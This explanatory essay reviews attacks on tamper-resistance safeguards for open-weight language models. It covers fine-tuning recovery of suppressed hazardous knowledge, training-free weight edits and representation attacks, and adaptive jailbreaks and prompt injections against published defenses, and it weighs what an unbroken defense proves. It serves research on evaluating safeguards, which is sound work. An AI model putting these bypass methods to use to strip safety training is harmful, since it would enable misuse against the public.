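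Nobody had altered the model's weights, so the knowledge must have been there from the start. TAR's threat model excluded attacks through cleverly worded prompts, but an ordinary chat format hardly counts as one, since people who download a chat model will normally use it in this format. The measurement was wrong because it counted a change in how the model answers as a loss of knowledge.

The undefended model's results show how much the scoring method matters. When the software looked only at the four answer letters, accuracy fell from 71.1 percent in the standard format to 56.5 percent in the chat format, although the model's knowledge of biology was the same in both. A test that reads only the first letter can underestimate a model that tends to explain its answers.

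The newer TAR checkpoint did not have this weakness, scoring between 24 and 28 percent in all four combinations of format and opening marker. Testers cannot try every possible format, but Qi and colleagues recommend trying a few reasonable ones before concluding that a model has forgotten something.

### What TAR did to the rest of the model

Tamirisa and colleagues mainly used MMLU to measure how much their weapons-knowledge safeguard reduced the model's performance, and found a noticeable but moderate loss. Qi and colleagues ran a wider set of tests on the newer checkpoint.

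| Test | What it measures | Undefended model | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| MATH | Harder mathematics | 20.4 | 4.2 |
| BBH | Difficult reasoning tasks | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful, informative answers | 44.2 | 31.6 |
| SORRY-Bench | Harmful requests fulfilled | 22.2 | 32.2 |
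| HEx-PHI | Harmful requests fulfilled | 4.3 | 18.8 |

For these numbers, the researchers ran each test with and without the opening marker, because the model reacted strongly to it, and reported whichever result was better for TAR. In the less favorable format, the model solved 0.1 percent of the school mathematics problems and none of the programming tasks.

The gap between MMLU and the other tests comes from what they require the model to produce. MMLU, like WMDP, can be scored by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters. GSM8K requires the model to write out its working and then the answer, but the TAR model often produced unrelated words and fragments of computer code. A model can still rank four letters sensibly when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph. The TAR team measured usefulness with multiple-choice questions, which were unlikely to expose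 this damage.

The defense also damaged answers about ordinary biology. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4o to help write 100 harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and checked them by hand. They estimated how fluent the answers were from their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model, here GPT-2, predicts a text. Fluent text has a low perplexity. The undefended model's answers averaged 3.8, those of the first TAR checkpoint 5.0 and those of the newer one 16.4. Correcting the first checkpoint's weakness to other prompt formats had produced a model that could barely discuss biology.

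The last two rows of the table show that the TAR model fulfilled more harmful requests than the original, probably because the extra training weakened its refusals, as fine-tuning often does. A developer who adopted TAR to restrict knowledge of biological weapons would have released a model more willing to help with other kinds of harm, even without an attack.

### Whether the knowledge was gone

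Both defenses aim to remove harmful information, and Qi and colleagues proposed a way to check whether it is gone. If a model no longer contains certain knowledge, training it on data that lacks that knowledge should not bring it back. If the knowledge does come back, the defense had only made it harder to reach.

Independent researchers fine-tuned the representation noising checkpoint on 100 examples, none of which contained a harmful question or answer, and the model largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. The examples came from two small collections that earlier studies had linked to weakened refusals, so they do not represent harmless data in general. But 100 harmless exchanges cannot teach a model the contents of thousands of harmful answers. The information must have survived the defense, contrary to Rosati and colleagues' account of how their method works. Their main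 results covered attack data similar to the defense's own training data, so this experiment is stronger evidence against that account than against their narrower claim that the method resists such attacks.

For TAR, the researchers used the biology text that Tamirisa and colleagues had set aside as knowledge the model should keep. Training on it recovered most of the model's WMDP biosecurity score, with either team's software. This evidence is a little less clean because the WMDP questions test expert knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge, so a model might learn some of the answers from legitimate biology. That explanation is less plausible because, with some settings and seeds, training on biology text also restored the model's scores on chemical security and cybersecurity. Biology texts don't teach cybersecurity, so the training must have restored access to knowledge that TAR had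 suppressed.

By contrast, the TAR team's own fine-tuning on economics texts had left the hazardous-knowledge score almost unchanged. The two results are compatible, because one kind of harmless training may repair a damaged model while another does not. But a claim that knowledge has been removed must hold for every kind of training that does not reteach it, so a single recovery through such training refutes the claim.

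These experiments also change what developers should expect from attackers. An attacker may need only a small amount of ordinary text to recover knowledge that a safeguard merely hides, whereas restoring removed knowledge would require hazardous text, which may be hard to obtain. Qi and colleagues therefore want researchers to be careful with words such as "unlearning" and, before using such terms, to test whether training on unrelated data brings the knowledge back.

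### What the TAR team changed

On October 14, 2024, while Qi and colleagues were working, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) announced a corrected checkpoint in *tamper-resistance*, their public code repository, and asked people to use it for evaluations. Some of the data meant to preserve the model's general abilities contained a good deal of the material that TAR was supposed to suppress, so the model had been learning to keep and to lose the same knowledge. This explains why the first checkpoint answered so well in a chat format.

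Qi and colleagues say the corrected release was independent of their work and came after they had finished testing the first checkpoint, so outside scrutiny may not have caused it. When they repeated their tests on the new version, one weakness was gone, but the main ones remained and the model's biology answers were worse. A certifier would face the same problem whenever a developer replaced a checkpoint partway through an evaluation, because results for one set of weights may not hold for the next.

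The TAR team's response to the finding about seeds was more direct. They wrote that they could corroborate it, traced it to the data-loading fault and rewrote their claim. The two versions of the paper differ as follows:

| | Early version, 2024 | Conference version, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance claimed in the abstract | "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning" | "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning" |
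| Attacker's budget in the threat model | For example, 1,000 to 5,000 steps | For example, 500 steps |
| Number of adversaries | 28 | 26 |
| Average WMDP biosecurity score after attack | 31.3 percent | 35.2 percent |
| Conclusion in the abstract | "tamper-resistance is a tractable problem" | "progress on tamper-resistance is possible" |

Tamirisa and colleagues also averaged the new results over several seeds and stated that the defense does not cover attacks through prompts. The score after attack, still averaged over adversaries, rose by about four points even though the attacker's budget had shrunk.

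The choice of 500 steps comes from an experiment in which the defenders repeated a 1,000-step attack five times, changing the order of the data each time. In all five runs the attacker's error stayed high for about 500 steps, after which the runs diverged. This supports the revised paper's narrower claim for that attack, but the repeats varied only the order of the data, and the re-examination had shown that the schedule also matters. Qi and colleagues did not directly test the narrower claim, because all their attacks on TAR ran for 1,000 steps.

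TAR simulated attacks of only 64 steps, but the resulting resistance lasted several times longer. In the same type of test, an attacker needed fewer than 20 steps to bring the error of a model protected by LLMU, an earlier unlearning method, down to the recovery level. Qi and colleagues credit both teams with early progress on a hard problem, and accept that the defenses may make attacks harder in some cases and that later versions may do better. They also argue that a defense can be worthwhile without stopping a determined attacker. One that keeps ordinary users from accidentally weakening a model's refusals would be useful, provided its developers claim only that.

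## When an attack lies outside the claim

Qi and colleagues kept their attacks within the threat models of the two defenses, so their results counted directly against the published claims. In 2026, other teams got harmful answers from defended models without fine-tuning, which was the only form of tampering the defenders had claimed to resist. Whether such a result refutes a defense depends on how a break is defined.

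### What counts as a break

Suppose a research group releases a model with weights θ. Its threat model permits a set of attacks, A, and the group claims that none of them will push the model's harm score above a limit h. If a(θ) is the model after attack a, then:

claim: harm(a(θ)) ≤ h for every attack a in A

break: harm(a(θ)) > h for at least one attack a in A

A break therefore requires the weights that the claim describes, an attack that the threat model permits, and a score past the limit on the claim's own measure. Several other results are easy to mistake for one:

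| Result | What the outsider did | What it puts in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Failed replication | Repeated the defenders' own test and got a different figure | The evidence for the claim |
| Attack outside the threat model | Succeeded with an attack that is not in A | Any wider reading of the claim |
| Break of a re-implementation | Rebuilt the defense and attacked the copy | Either the method or the copy |
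| Proof of a side effect | Showed that the defense damages something else | Whether the defense is worth using |

If a claim sets a limit of 15 percent and the defenders report 8, an outsider who repeats the test and gets 12 has failed to replicate the result, but the claim still stands. A defense can also have side effects even if its claim is true. TAR would have damaged the model's performance in school mathematics just as much if no attack had ever removed the safeguard.

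Because the TAR team narrowed its claim, a successful 1,000-step attack breaks the 2024 version but lies outside the 2025 one, so anyone reporting a break has to say which version it refutes. The first TAR checkpoint is also hard to classify, because it revealed its knowledge in an ordinary chat format when nobody had attacked it. But leaving the weights unchanged counts as an attack that every threat model permits, so the claim fails if a fair measurement puts the unmodified model over the limit.

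Attacks on a copy of a defense are hard to judge because the original claim can concern either one checkpoint or a recipe. If the defenders say only that their released weights resist attack, breaking a copy proves nothing about those weights. If they say that anyone who follows their method will get a resistant model, a faithful copy is a fair target, and the dispute is then about whether the copy was faithful.

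### SEAM, a defense meant to backfire

Representation noising and TAR try to stop an attacker's training from working. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Model*, proposed a defense called SEAM that lets the attacker train but makes the training ruin the model. Leaving out the constants that weight its parts, the objective is:

loss = −log(error on harmful answers) + error on refusals + cos(g_harm, g_ok)

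The first term makes the model worse at producing harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps to restore that ability. The second term keeps the model refusing harmful requests. Wang and colleagues found that without the second term, the model's general performance fell almost to the level of random guessing.

The third term sets the trap. The gradient g_harm is the direction in which a change to the weights raises the model's error on harmful answers fastest, and g_ok is the same for harmless text. Fine-tuning on harmful answers moves the weights a short distance η against g_harm. To a first approximation, that step changes the error on harmless text by

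−η × |g_harm| × |g_ok| × cos(g_harm, g_ok)

When the two gradients point in opposite directions, the cosine is −1 and the whole expression is positive. Each step toward harmful answers then makes the model worse at everything else. Training on this term directly would require second derivatives, which take too much computation for billions of weights, so the team estimates the term's effect from ordinary gradients and proves a bound on the error.

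On a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights, SEAM lowered the average score on four tests of general ability only from 51.6 to 50.8 percent. After the most aggressive of five fine-tuning attacks with 1,000 harmful examples, the score fell below 30 percent. Unlike the TAR team, Wang and colleagues stated a limit, counting a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10 percent while its general score stays above 30 percent. They report that no attack met both conditions in a wider comparison that varied the amount of data, the optimizer and the type of fine-tuning.

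Readers can check the rest of a paper against the limit it states. In a separate experiment, the team attacked the model using categories of harm left out of SEAM's training. The gentlest of these attacks left the model with a harmfulness score of 11.7 percent and a general score of 49.7 percent, which counts as compromised under the team's own rule. The same attack took the undefended model to 27.1 percent harmfulness, so the defense still helped, and the 1.7-point margin might disappear in another run. Read strictly, though, the team reported a small break of its own defense in a section that describes SEAM as effective on unfamiliar harms.

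The formula also shows where SEAM's protection ends. It describes short steps along the harmful gradient from the released weights, so an attacker who does not train the model does not trigger the defense.

### Attacks that need no training

Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and SEAM against two cheap attacks that researchers already knew about and that involve no training. One edits the weights directly, and the other leaves them alone and works through the model's input. Their summary is that attack success rates on defended models rose from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. These are the rates, in percent, for a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion weights:

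| Test set | Defense | No attack | Input attack | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None added | 13 | 20 | 85 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 |
| AdvBench | None added | 5 | 10 | 97 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 |
| HarmBench | None added | 7 | 11 | 97 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 |

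At this size, the weight edit caused most of the damage. Under the edit, SEAM's rates came close to those of the model with no added defense, while TAR's stayed lower on all three test sets. Kuo and colleagues suggest that TAR's training pushes harder against harmful behavior. They also found that TAR's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests stayed further apart than SEAM's after the edit.

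TAR's advantage may partly reflect a weaker model. The TAR version scored 47.4 percent on MMLU, compared with 63.0 for SEAM and 68.0 for the model with no added defense, and a grader has fewer answers to mark as harmful when a model writes poor ones. The advantage also depended on the model family. On a small Gemma model from Google, the weight edit reached 76 percent against TAR and 80 percent against SEAM.

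The input attack clearly lies outside both threat models, since TAR's excludes attacks through prompts and Wang and colleagues assumed typical harmful fine-tuning. The weight edit is harder to classify for TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues describe an attacker with unrestricted access and limited computing power who can modify the weights directly, and they call any such modification tampering. They then limit their study "solely" to fine-tuning. Because that limit is explicit, on a strict reading the edit lies outside the claim, even though it fits their description of tampering.

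In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk hosted by the safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker counts changes to a model's hidden activations as tampering, along with changes to its weights. By that usage, a defense tested only against fine-tuning has shown resistance to one type of tampering, which is less than a reader who saw only the words "tamper-resistant" would expect.

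*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, makes this criticism directly, calling robustness to fine-tuning an incomplete notion of tamper resistance. The researchers tested three open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B, a small model whose developers had built safety into its initial training, and a one-billion-weight Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. Two types of tampering that require no training, one through the prompt and the other through internal representations, substantially raised the rate of harmful responses. This makes it less likely that the weakness is limited to the models Kuo and colleagues built.

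### Who checks the attackers

A second reason Kuo and colleagues' results are not breaks of the published defenses is that the team trained its own copies of TAR and SEAM, on models with one to eight billion weights. The TAR copies trained against simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, while the original used 64. The SEAM copies trained for 2,000 steps instead of 500, and on different data. The team also copied only TAR's refusal version, which is weaker than the one that restricts weapons knowledge.

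The SEAM copy may not have worked even against fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned their eight-billion-weight models on a mixture of harmful and harmless data, and the attack success rate reached 76.6 percent for the model with no added defense, 50.4 for TAR and 73.4 for SEAM. In a similar test by Wang and colleagues on Llama 2, the undefended model also reached 76.6 percent, but SEAM reached only 9.5. The data, model and grader differed, so SEAM may transfer badly to newer models. Or the copy may have lacked the property that makes SEAM a defense, in which case the copy's 96 percent on AdvBench is weak evidence about the original.

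The scoring favored the attacker as well. On the largest model, the team tried 96 variants of the weight edit and counted a request as fulfilled if any variant produced a harmful answer. The no-attack rate has no comparable search behind it. For the SEAM copy, the reported rates climb steeply with the number of variants:

| Test set | 1 variant, chosen at random | 5 variants | 20 variants | All 96 |
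|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 4% | 16% | 39% | 73% |
| AdvBench | 4% | 16% | 49% | 96% |
| HarmBench | 5% | 22% | 56% | 93% |

The last column describes an attacker who puts each request to 96 altered models and can recognize a useful answer. This attack is feasible because the variants need no training. The column does not describe someone who downloads one altered copy from another user. The best single variant must do at least as well as the average one and no better than all 96 together, so its success rate on BeaverTails is between 4 and 73 percent. That range is too wide to determine how dangerous a shared copy would be.

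Some of the numbers also conflict. For the weight edit against the largest TAR copy on HarmBench, one table gives 33 percent and another gives 77 percent for the full search. The copy fulfilled 29 percent of those requests with no attack, so the edit either barely mattered or more than doubled the rate. That 29 percent is also an exception to the paper's statement that defended models started below 10 percent. Kuo and colleagues posted the paper in May 2026, and their October revision still contains both the 33 and 77 percent figures. For the smallest SEAM copy on BeaverTails, three tables give 38, 43 and 23 percent for the same attack.

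The choice of grader matters too. When the team used a different grading model and a separate set of BeaverTails questions, the weight edit succeeded against TAR 83 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent in the main results. Against SEAM it succeeded 98 percent of the time, so the large gap between the two defenses mostly disappeared. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, a conference abstract that appears to describe the same study, also gives a different top for the headline range, 97 percent, which in the main results is the rate for the model with no added defense.

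Despite these problems, the basic finding still holds. The weight edit raised harmful answers on every SEAM copy, across three model sizes and three model families, usually by a wide margin. But the problems make the exact rates, and the ranking of TAR above SEAM, much less certain than the summary suggests.

Attackers can overreach even when they stay inside the threat model. In *One Step to the Side*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 defenses and attacked six of them with fine-tuning designed around how such defenses work. Averaged over three seeds, harm scores rose by 0.20 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, while general ability mostly held steady. Those who defend against fine-tuning claim that their methods withstand this kind of attack, so the results are good candidates for breaks, at least where the team used the defenders' checkpoints or code.

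Zloczower and colleagues then write that their attack also covers representation noising, TAR and SEAM, none of which were among the six. They reason that all these defenses protect only a region around the released weights or an expected attack path, and they may be right. However, in the only direct test of a similar idea on SEAM, Wang and colleagues had themselves tried an adaptive attack and reported that the model resisted it. That SEAM would fail against the new attack remains a prediction until someone tests it.

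A mistaken claim that a defense is broken may lead developers to drop a method that works or researchers to stop improving it. The defenders are well placed to check an attack, as the TAR team was for the finding about random seeds, because they have the original weights and a strong motive to find errors. A second outside team could also repeat the attack. Attackers can help by publishing their code and graded results, but the altered model is harder to share because it is what the safeguard was meant to prevent.

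### Judging the claim or judging the release

Even if better experiments confirm Kuo and colleagues' results on the original checkpoints, the defenders could still object that they published a claim of resistance to fine-tuning and should be judged only on that claim. If every successful attack that a paper didn't list counted as a failure of its defense, researchers would gain nothing by stating their limits, and nobody could publish a partial solution.

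The objection also assumes that partial solutions add up. Tamirisa and colleagues suggest combining their method with a defense against prompts, and Kuo and colleagues offer some evidence that layering helps. Their defense, ART, simulates the weight edit during training. Alone, it cut the edit's success rate on the largest model from 99 to 65 percent but did nothing against fine-tuning. Adding ART to TAR lowered the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled from 50.4 to 43.0 percent after fine-tuning, and from 83 to a still high 67 percent after the edit.

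The opposing argument starts from the attacker, who has no reason to respect a threat model. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a team that builds tools for testing open-weight models concludes that there are few ways to defend them and many ways to compromise them. If an attacker can choose among routes that lead to the same result, only the cheapest one matters:

attacker's cost = the lower of (cost of fine-tuning, cost of the cheapest other route)

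Suppose that fine-tuning away a safeguard costs $2 and a training-free attack costs $1. A new defense raises the cost of fine-tuning to $2,000. Its inventors correctly report a thousandfold improvement, but an attacker who uses the training-free attack still pays $1.

Both arguments can be sound, because the second does not deny that the defense works as claimed. They disagree about whether fine-tuning and training-free attacks lead to the same result. Kuo and colleagues argue that they often do, since a pretrained model already holds much harmful knowledge and fine-tuning often only removes its refusals. That is plausible for a refusal safeguard. But if a developer has truly removed the knowledge, or never let the model learn it, a training-free attack has no such knowledge to elicit. The attacker must then teach it to the model, so resistance to fine-tuning matters most.

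TAR's weapons-knowledge version is an intermediate case. Much of the knowledge had survived, but changing the question format did not elicit it from the corrected checkpoint, and Kuo and colleagues did not test that version.

The two standards therefore suit different decisions. Someone comparing methods, or deciding whether a research team reported its work honestly, should judge the defense against the team's claim, because that shows which part of the problem the method solves. A developer about to publish weights needs to know what a person with a copy can do by any affordable means. A break of the narrow claim matters to this developer too, but the absence of one is not enough to decide whether to publish.

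The wording of release requirements can obscure this difference. Tse and colleagues write that safeguards on open-weight models must survive adversarial fine-tuning. A developer could meet that requirement with a model that fails against a less demanding attack. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* instead recommends testing prompts, internal representations and weights before release, and the test suite *TamperBench* (2026) assumes an attacker with full access to weights and representations.

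It is hard to decide where a wider requirement should stop. Casper and colleagues want evaluators to consider the full range of tampering, but they acknowledge that exhaustive testing would take too much computing, because even standard fine-tuning can vary in many ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats estimating worst-case behavior under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem. Limited computing is a reason to leave out some demanding attacks, but it is a poor excuse for skipping attacks that an outsider could run with very little computing or effort, since the developer could try them just as easily.

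## What it shows when a defense has not been broken

A developer who surveys the published defenses will find some with breaks against them and others with none, and may take a clean record as a recommendation. The reasoning behind informal certification runs as follows:

1. Capable people attack weak defenses.
2. Their attacks on weak defenses usually succeed.
3. They publish their successes.
4. Therefore, a defense that nobody has publicly broken is probably strong.

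The first three steps combine into the chance that a weak defense ends up with a published break:

chance of a published break = share attacked × success rate × share published

If each factor is 90 percent, the product is 73 percent, and more than a quarter of weak defenses keep a clean record. The conclusion also depends on what share of defenses were strong to begin with, which the list leaves out. If very few were, most of the clean records belong to weak defenses.

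### Why cryptographers trust old ciphers

The argument works best in cryptography. In *Schneier's Law*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier observes that anyone can design a cipher that they cannot break themselves. He adds that the only way to show that nobody else can break it is to have the best cryptographers analyze it for years.

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2001, has received more scrutiny than almost any other encryption algorithm, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). AES scrambles a text in rounds, ten in its most common version, and researchers practice on weakened versions with fewer. In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported that an AI model had made the leading attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The improved attack still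 takes about 2⁸⁹ cipher operations, and the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ texts of the attacker's choosing. A computer performing a trillion of those operations per second would need almost 20 million years to carry them out.

No practical attack on AES is known after 25 years, which is good evidence that it is secure. Skilled people had strong reasons to look for one, and because they also publish partial progress, outsiders can see how far the known attacks are from breaking the full cipher.

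Most designs never get that attention. Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, describes a client who wanted his own encryption algorithm. Schneier's company broke the first version in a day, the second in two days, and then the third. The fourth survived the 40 hours of analysis that the contract covered, and the client was satisfied. Schneier thought the client was in some ways worse off than before, because the algorithm was no longer obviously flawed. A competent reviewer with a few days to spare would probably find nothing, and unless a prominent product adopted the algorithm, perhaps nobody would ever look harder.

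### What became of 69 submissions

Some designs get serious scrutiny, more than the client's algorithm but less than AES, and there are figures for one large group of them. In 2017, NIST posted 69 submissions to a competition for encryption and signature methods that would withstand quantum computers. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), Bernstein, a cryptographer who often criticizes NIST, counted how many had since been broken. He called a submission broken if researchers knew how to defeat its smallest proposed version with less computation than trying every key of AES's smallest key size.

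| Group | Submissions | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Still unbroken at the end of the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |

The middle row directly tests the argument for informal certification. These 48 designs had survived about a year of public review by motivated experts, and attackers broke a quarter of them within five more years. Bernstein compared this with the optimistic hypothesis that such survivors have at least a 90 percent chance of being secure. If that were true, 12 or more of the 48 would fail about once in 450 tries.

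Some of the 12 breaks are theoretical, with estimates as high as 2⁹⁷ operations, but attackers have carried out at least five. One of the five broke SIKE weeks after NIST had advanced it to a fourth round. Anthropic notes that the attack took an hour on a laptop.

The first round caught at most about 64 percent of the weak submissions, since reviewers broke 21 in that round and 33 are now known to be weak. The share would fall if more of the remaining designs proved breakable, which Bernstein warns may happen.

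NIST's own choices predicted security no better than survival alone. NIST kept 10 of the 12 survivors that later failed but only 18 of the other 36. Bernstein calculates that a random choice would do this badly less than 1 percent of the time, though he cautions that the failures were not independent. Four of them belonged to one mathematical family and were broken together. Safeguards that share a central idea carry the same risk, since one new attack could break several previously unbroken ones at once.

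### Do the assumptions hold for AI defenses?

Machine learning researchers have little reason to attack a particular defense. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoAdvExBench* that academics typically do not regard breaking a single defense as a research contribution. Attack papers therefore tend to identify a fault that many defenses share and break eight, nine, ten or thirteen at once. An unusual defense may go untested because it doesn't fit into such a group. Only a minority of the defenses for open-weight models have faced a serious outside attack.

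When capable people do attack a defense, they usually break it. The longest record of such attacks is on defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Carlini and colleagues count over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

Defenses for language models have a similar record. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defenses against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get forbidden answers) and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Two defenses that add protective wording to the prompt let through as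 few as 1 percent of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but more than 95 percent of the adapted ones. The attack success rate against a model trained to ignore injected instructions rose from 2 to 96 percent. They also tested filters, which are separate programs that screen a model's inputs, and the most resistant one failed 71 percent of the time.

These attacks manipulated the model's input without changing its weights, so they are not evidence about any particular tamper-resistance method. They do suggest that defenders' own tests are unreliable in related fields too, as they were for representation noising and TAR.

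A high success rate against published defenses means that attackers are good enough to find flaws, so their failure to break a defense is informative. It also means that few defenses were sound in the first place, which weakens the case for trusting one that survives.

How much a failed attack shows about a defense depends on who made it. Carlini and colleagues built AI agents to attack defenses against adversarial examples. One agent broke 75 percent of a set of simplified teaching examples but only 13 percent of the real research implementations, and the best agent on the real ones reached 21 percent. Anyone who treated the agents' failures as certification would have approved most of the real implementations. The first agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and newer models would presumably do better. On a selection of Nasr and colleagues' tests, an automated search succeeded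 69 percent of the time, while the human entrants in a competition collectively succeeded every time.

At least one approach has held up under long scrutiny. Nasr and colleagues credit adversarial training, which generates new attacks on an image classifier throughout its training, with meaningful robustness, but only within the space of attacks used in that training. TAR uses a related approach, but its protection failed against attacks that its simulations had not covered.

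The assumption that attackers publish is the hardest to check, because an unpublished success looks the same as no attack. MD5, a method for computing short fingerprints of files, appeared in 1992, and researchers publicly broke it in 2004. In 2012, analysts discovered that espionage software called Flame had used an unpublished variant of the attack. Someone who strips a safeguard from a downloaded model to misuse it also has little reason to publish. Even an honest researcher may decide that a quick success against an obscure defense isn't worth writing up.

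### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much these assumptions matter. Imagine 1,000 published defenses, of which 50, or 5 percent, are sound. A competent attacker breaks an unsound defense 90 percent of the time and never breaks a sound one. Every success reaches the public. If *a* is the share of defenses that a competent attacker seriously tries to break, then

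chance that an unbroken defense is sound = 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − 0.9a))

The 0.95 is the unsound share, and the bracket after it is the chance that an unsound defense keeps a clean record.

| Share seriously attacked | Unsound defenses broken | Defenses left unbroken | Chance that an unbroken one is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86 of 950 | 914 | 5.5% |
| 50% | 428 of 950 | 572 | 8.7% |
| 90% | 770 of 950 | 230 | 22% |
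| 100% | 855 of 950 | 145 | 34% |

If attackers try one defense in ten, a clean record raises the chance that a defense is sound only from 5 to 5.5 percent, because nearly every defense has a clean record, including the bad ones. If attackers try nine in ten, the chance rises to 22 percent, but a developer who relied on such a defense would still be wrong about four times in five.

The result also depends heavily on the other assumptions. If attackers try nine defenses in ten but publish only half of their successes, it falls from 22 percent to 8 percent. If the defenses received as much scrutiny as the post-quantum submissions did in their first round, when reviewers caught at most 64 percent of the weak submissions, it would be about 13 percent.

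The starting figure of 5 percent is only an illustration, but past attacks give some idea of the plausible range. Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 defenses they attacked. By the calculation used earlier for repeated runs, that result is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with as many as 22 percent of such defenses being sound. If 22 percent are sound and nine in ten defenses are attacked, an unbroken defense has about a 60 percent chance of being sound. This estimate treats the 12 as a random sample, though Nasr and colleagues chose them to cover a range of techniques, and it applies a result about prompt attacks to weight tampering.

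In the last row of the table, a competent attacker is known to have tried and failed to break the defense. This raises the chance that the defense is sound to 34 percent, far more than the absence of any report does when few defenses are attacked. But attackers get little credit for writing up failures, so the public record mostly lacks the reports that would be the strongest evidence for a defense.

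### Why one break outweighs many failed attacks

A single successful attack within the threat model refutes a claim of tamper resistance, but a failed attack rules out only one of very many possible attacks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove a defense robust, and that an evaluation can at most "*fail to prove that the defense is broken!*" Schneier made the same point about cipher reviews in 1999.

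A break is also easier to check. Other people can run the attack on the same checkpoint and see whether the harm score passes the limit. Attackers make mistakes, but these change the calculation very little. If 2 percent of competent attacks on sound defenses produced a mistaken report of a break, a defense with a reported break would have about a 0.1 percent chance of being sound, compared with 5 percent before the report.

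Failed attacks quickly strengthen the case that a defense is sound only if each is independent of the earlier ones. In the imaginary population, two independent failed attacks would raise the chance of soundness to 84 percent, and three would raise it to 98 percent. But real attackers read the same papers and use the same software, so a flaw that one team misses may be missed by the next team as well. The right-hand column below assumes that 5 percent of the unsound defenses have a flaw that no current method can find.

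| Competent attacks, all failed | If current methods can find every flaw | If 5% of unsound defenses hide their flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 34% | 27% |
| 2 | 84% | 47% |
| 3 | 98% | 51% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 51% |

In the right-hand column, the chance never rises above about 51 percent, however many teams try. After the first few attempts, more attacks of the same kind add almost nothing, and only a new kind of attack can distinguish sound defenses from those with hidden flaws. Three attacks that use different methods are therefore better evidence for a developer than thirty variations on one. TAR's original list of 28 adversaries also has too little variety.

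Schneier's client shows another way support can mislead. He kept repairing the algorithm until it survived a 40-hour test, so the process selected for a design that could outlast that particular test. A research team that patches its defense after each outside attack does something similar. Schneier says most good cryptographic systems became good through this cycle of breaking and fixing. But those systems went through it in public, with many people attacking them over many years.

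### What ciphers have that safeguards lack

AES has not changed since 2001, so each failed attack adds to the evidence that it is secure. Safeguards change much faster. For example, the TAR team replaced its checkpoint partway through the outside re-examination. When a developer applies a published method to a new model, nobody has yet attacked the resulting weights. The method's record against earlier attacks is only weak evidence about those weights, because Rosati and colleagues had to search for new training settings each time they moved representation noising to another model.

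Many ciphers also rest on hardness arguments. The designers of a public-key system, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret, base it on a mathematical problem such as factoring large numbers. Ideally, they prove that anyone who breaks the system could also solve the problem. All the work mathematicians have done on the problem then counts as testing of the system.

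These proofs can be weaker than they sound. Bernstein's blog post *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) discusses systems based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Supporters of the new standard ML-KEM cite a proof that links typical cases of its underlying problem to the hardest cases of another problem. According to Bernstein, the most careful version of such a proof, even for a simpler system, does not work in dimensions as low as 10,000, and ML-KEM uses at most 1,024. For a related system, FrodoKEM, he found an attack that contradicted what the designers had claimed but not what they had proved.

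Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) state in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that no existing method for making open-weight models resist further training offers a theoretical guarantee. They tested TAR and representation noising, a defense whose development Domenic Rosati also led, on a Llama 3.1 model. Short fine-tuning attacks brought WMDP biosecurity scores back above 60 percent under both defenses, usually in fewer than 130 steps. Both resisted better only at the lowest learning rate, where TAR's score was still near 31 percent after 510 steps.

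The team then tried to supply the missing theory. Their method, SpecDef, stretches selected weight matrices and adds compensating layers. This leaves the model's answers unchanged but forces training to take steps too small to have much effect. They proved that SpecDef slows training when the user isn't trying to get around it. They also proved that an attacker who understands the method can undo it, and a broad class of similar defenses, using resources that grow only in proportion to the model's size.

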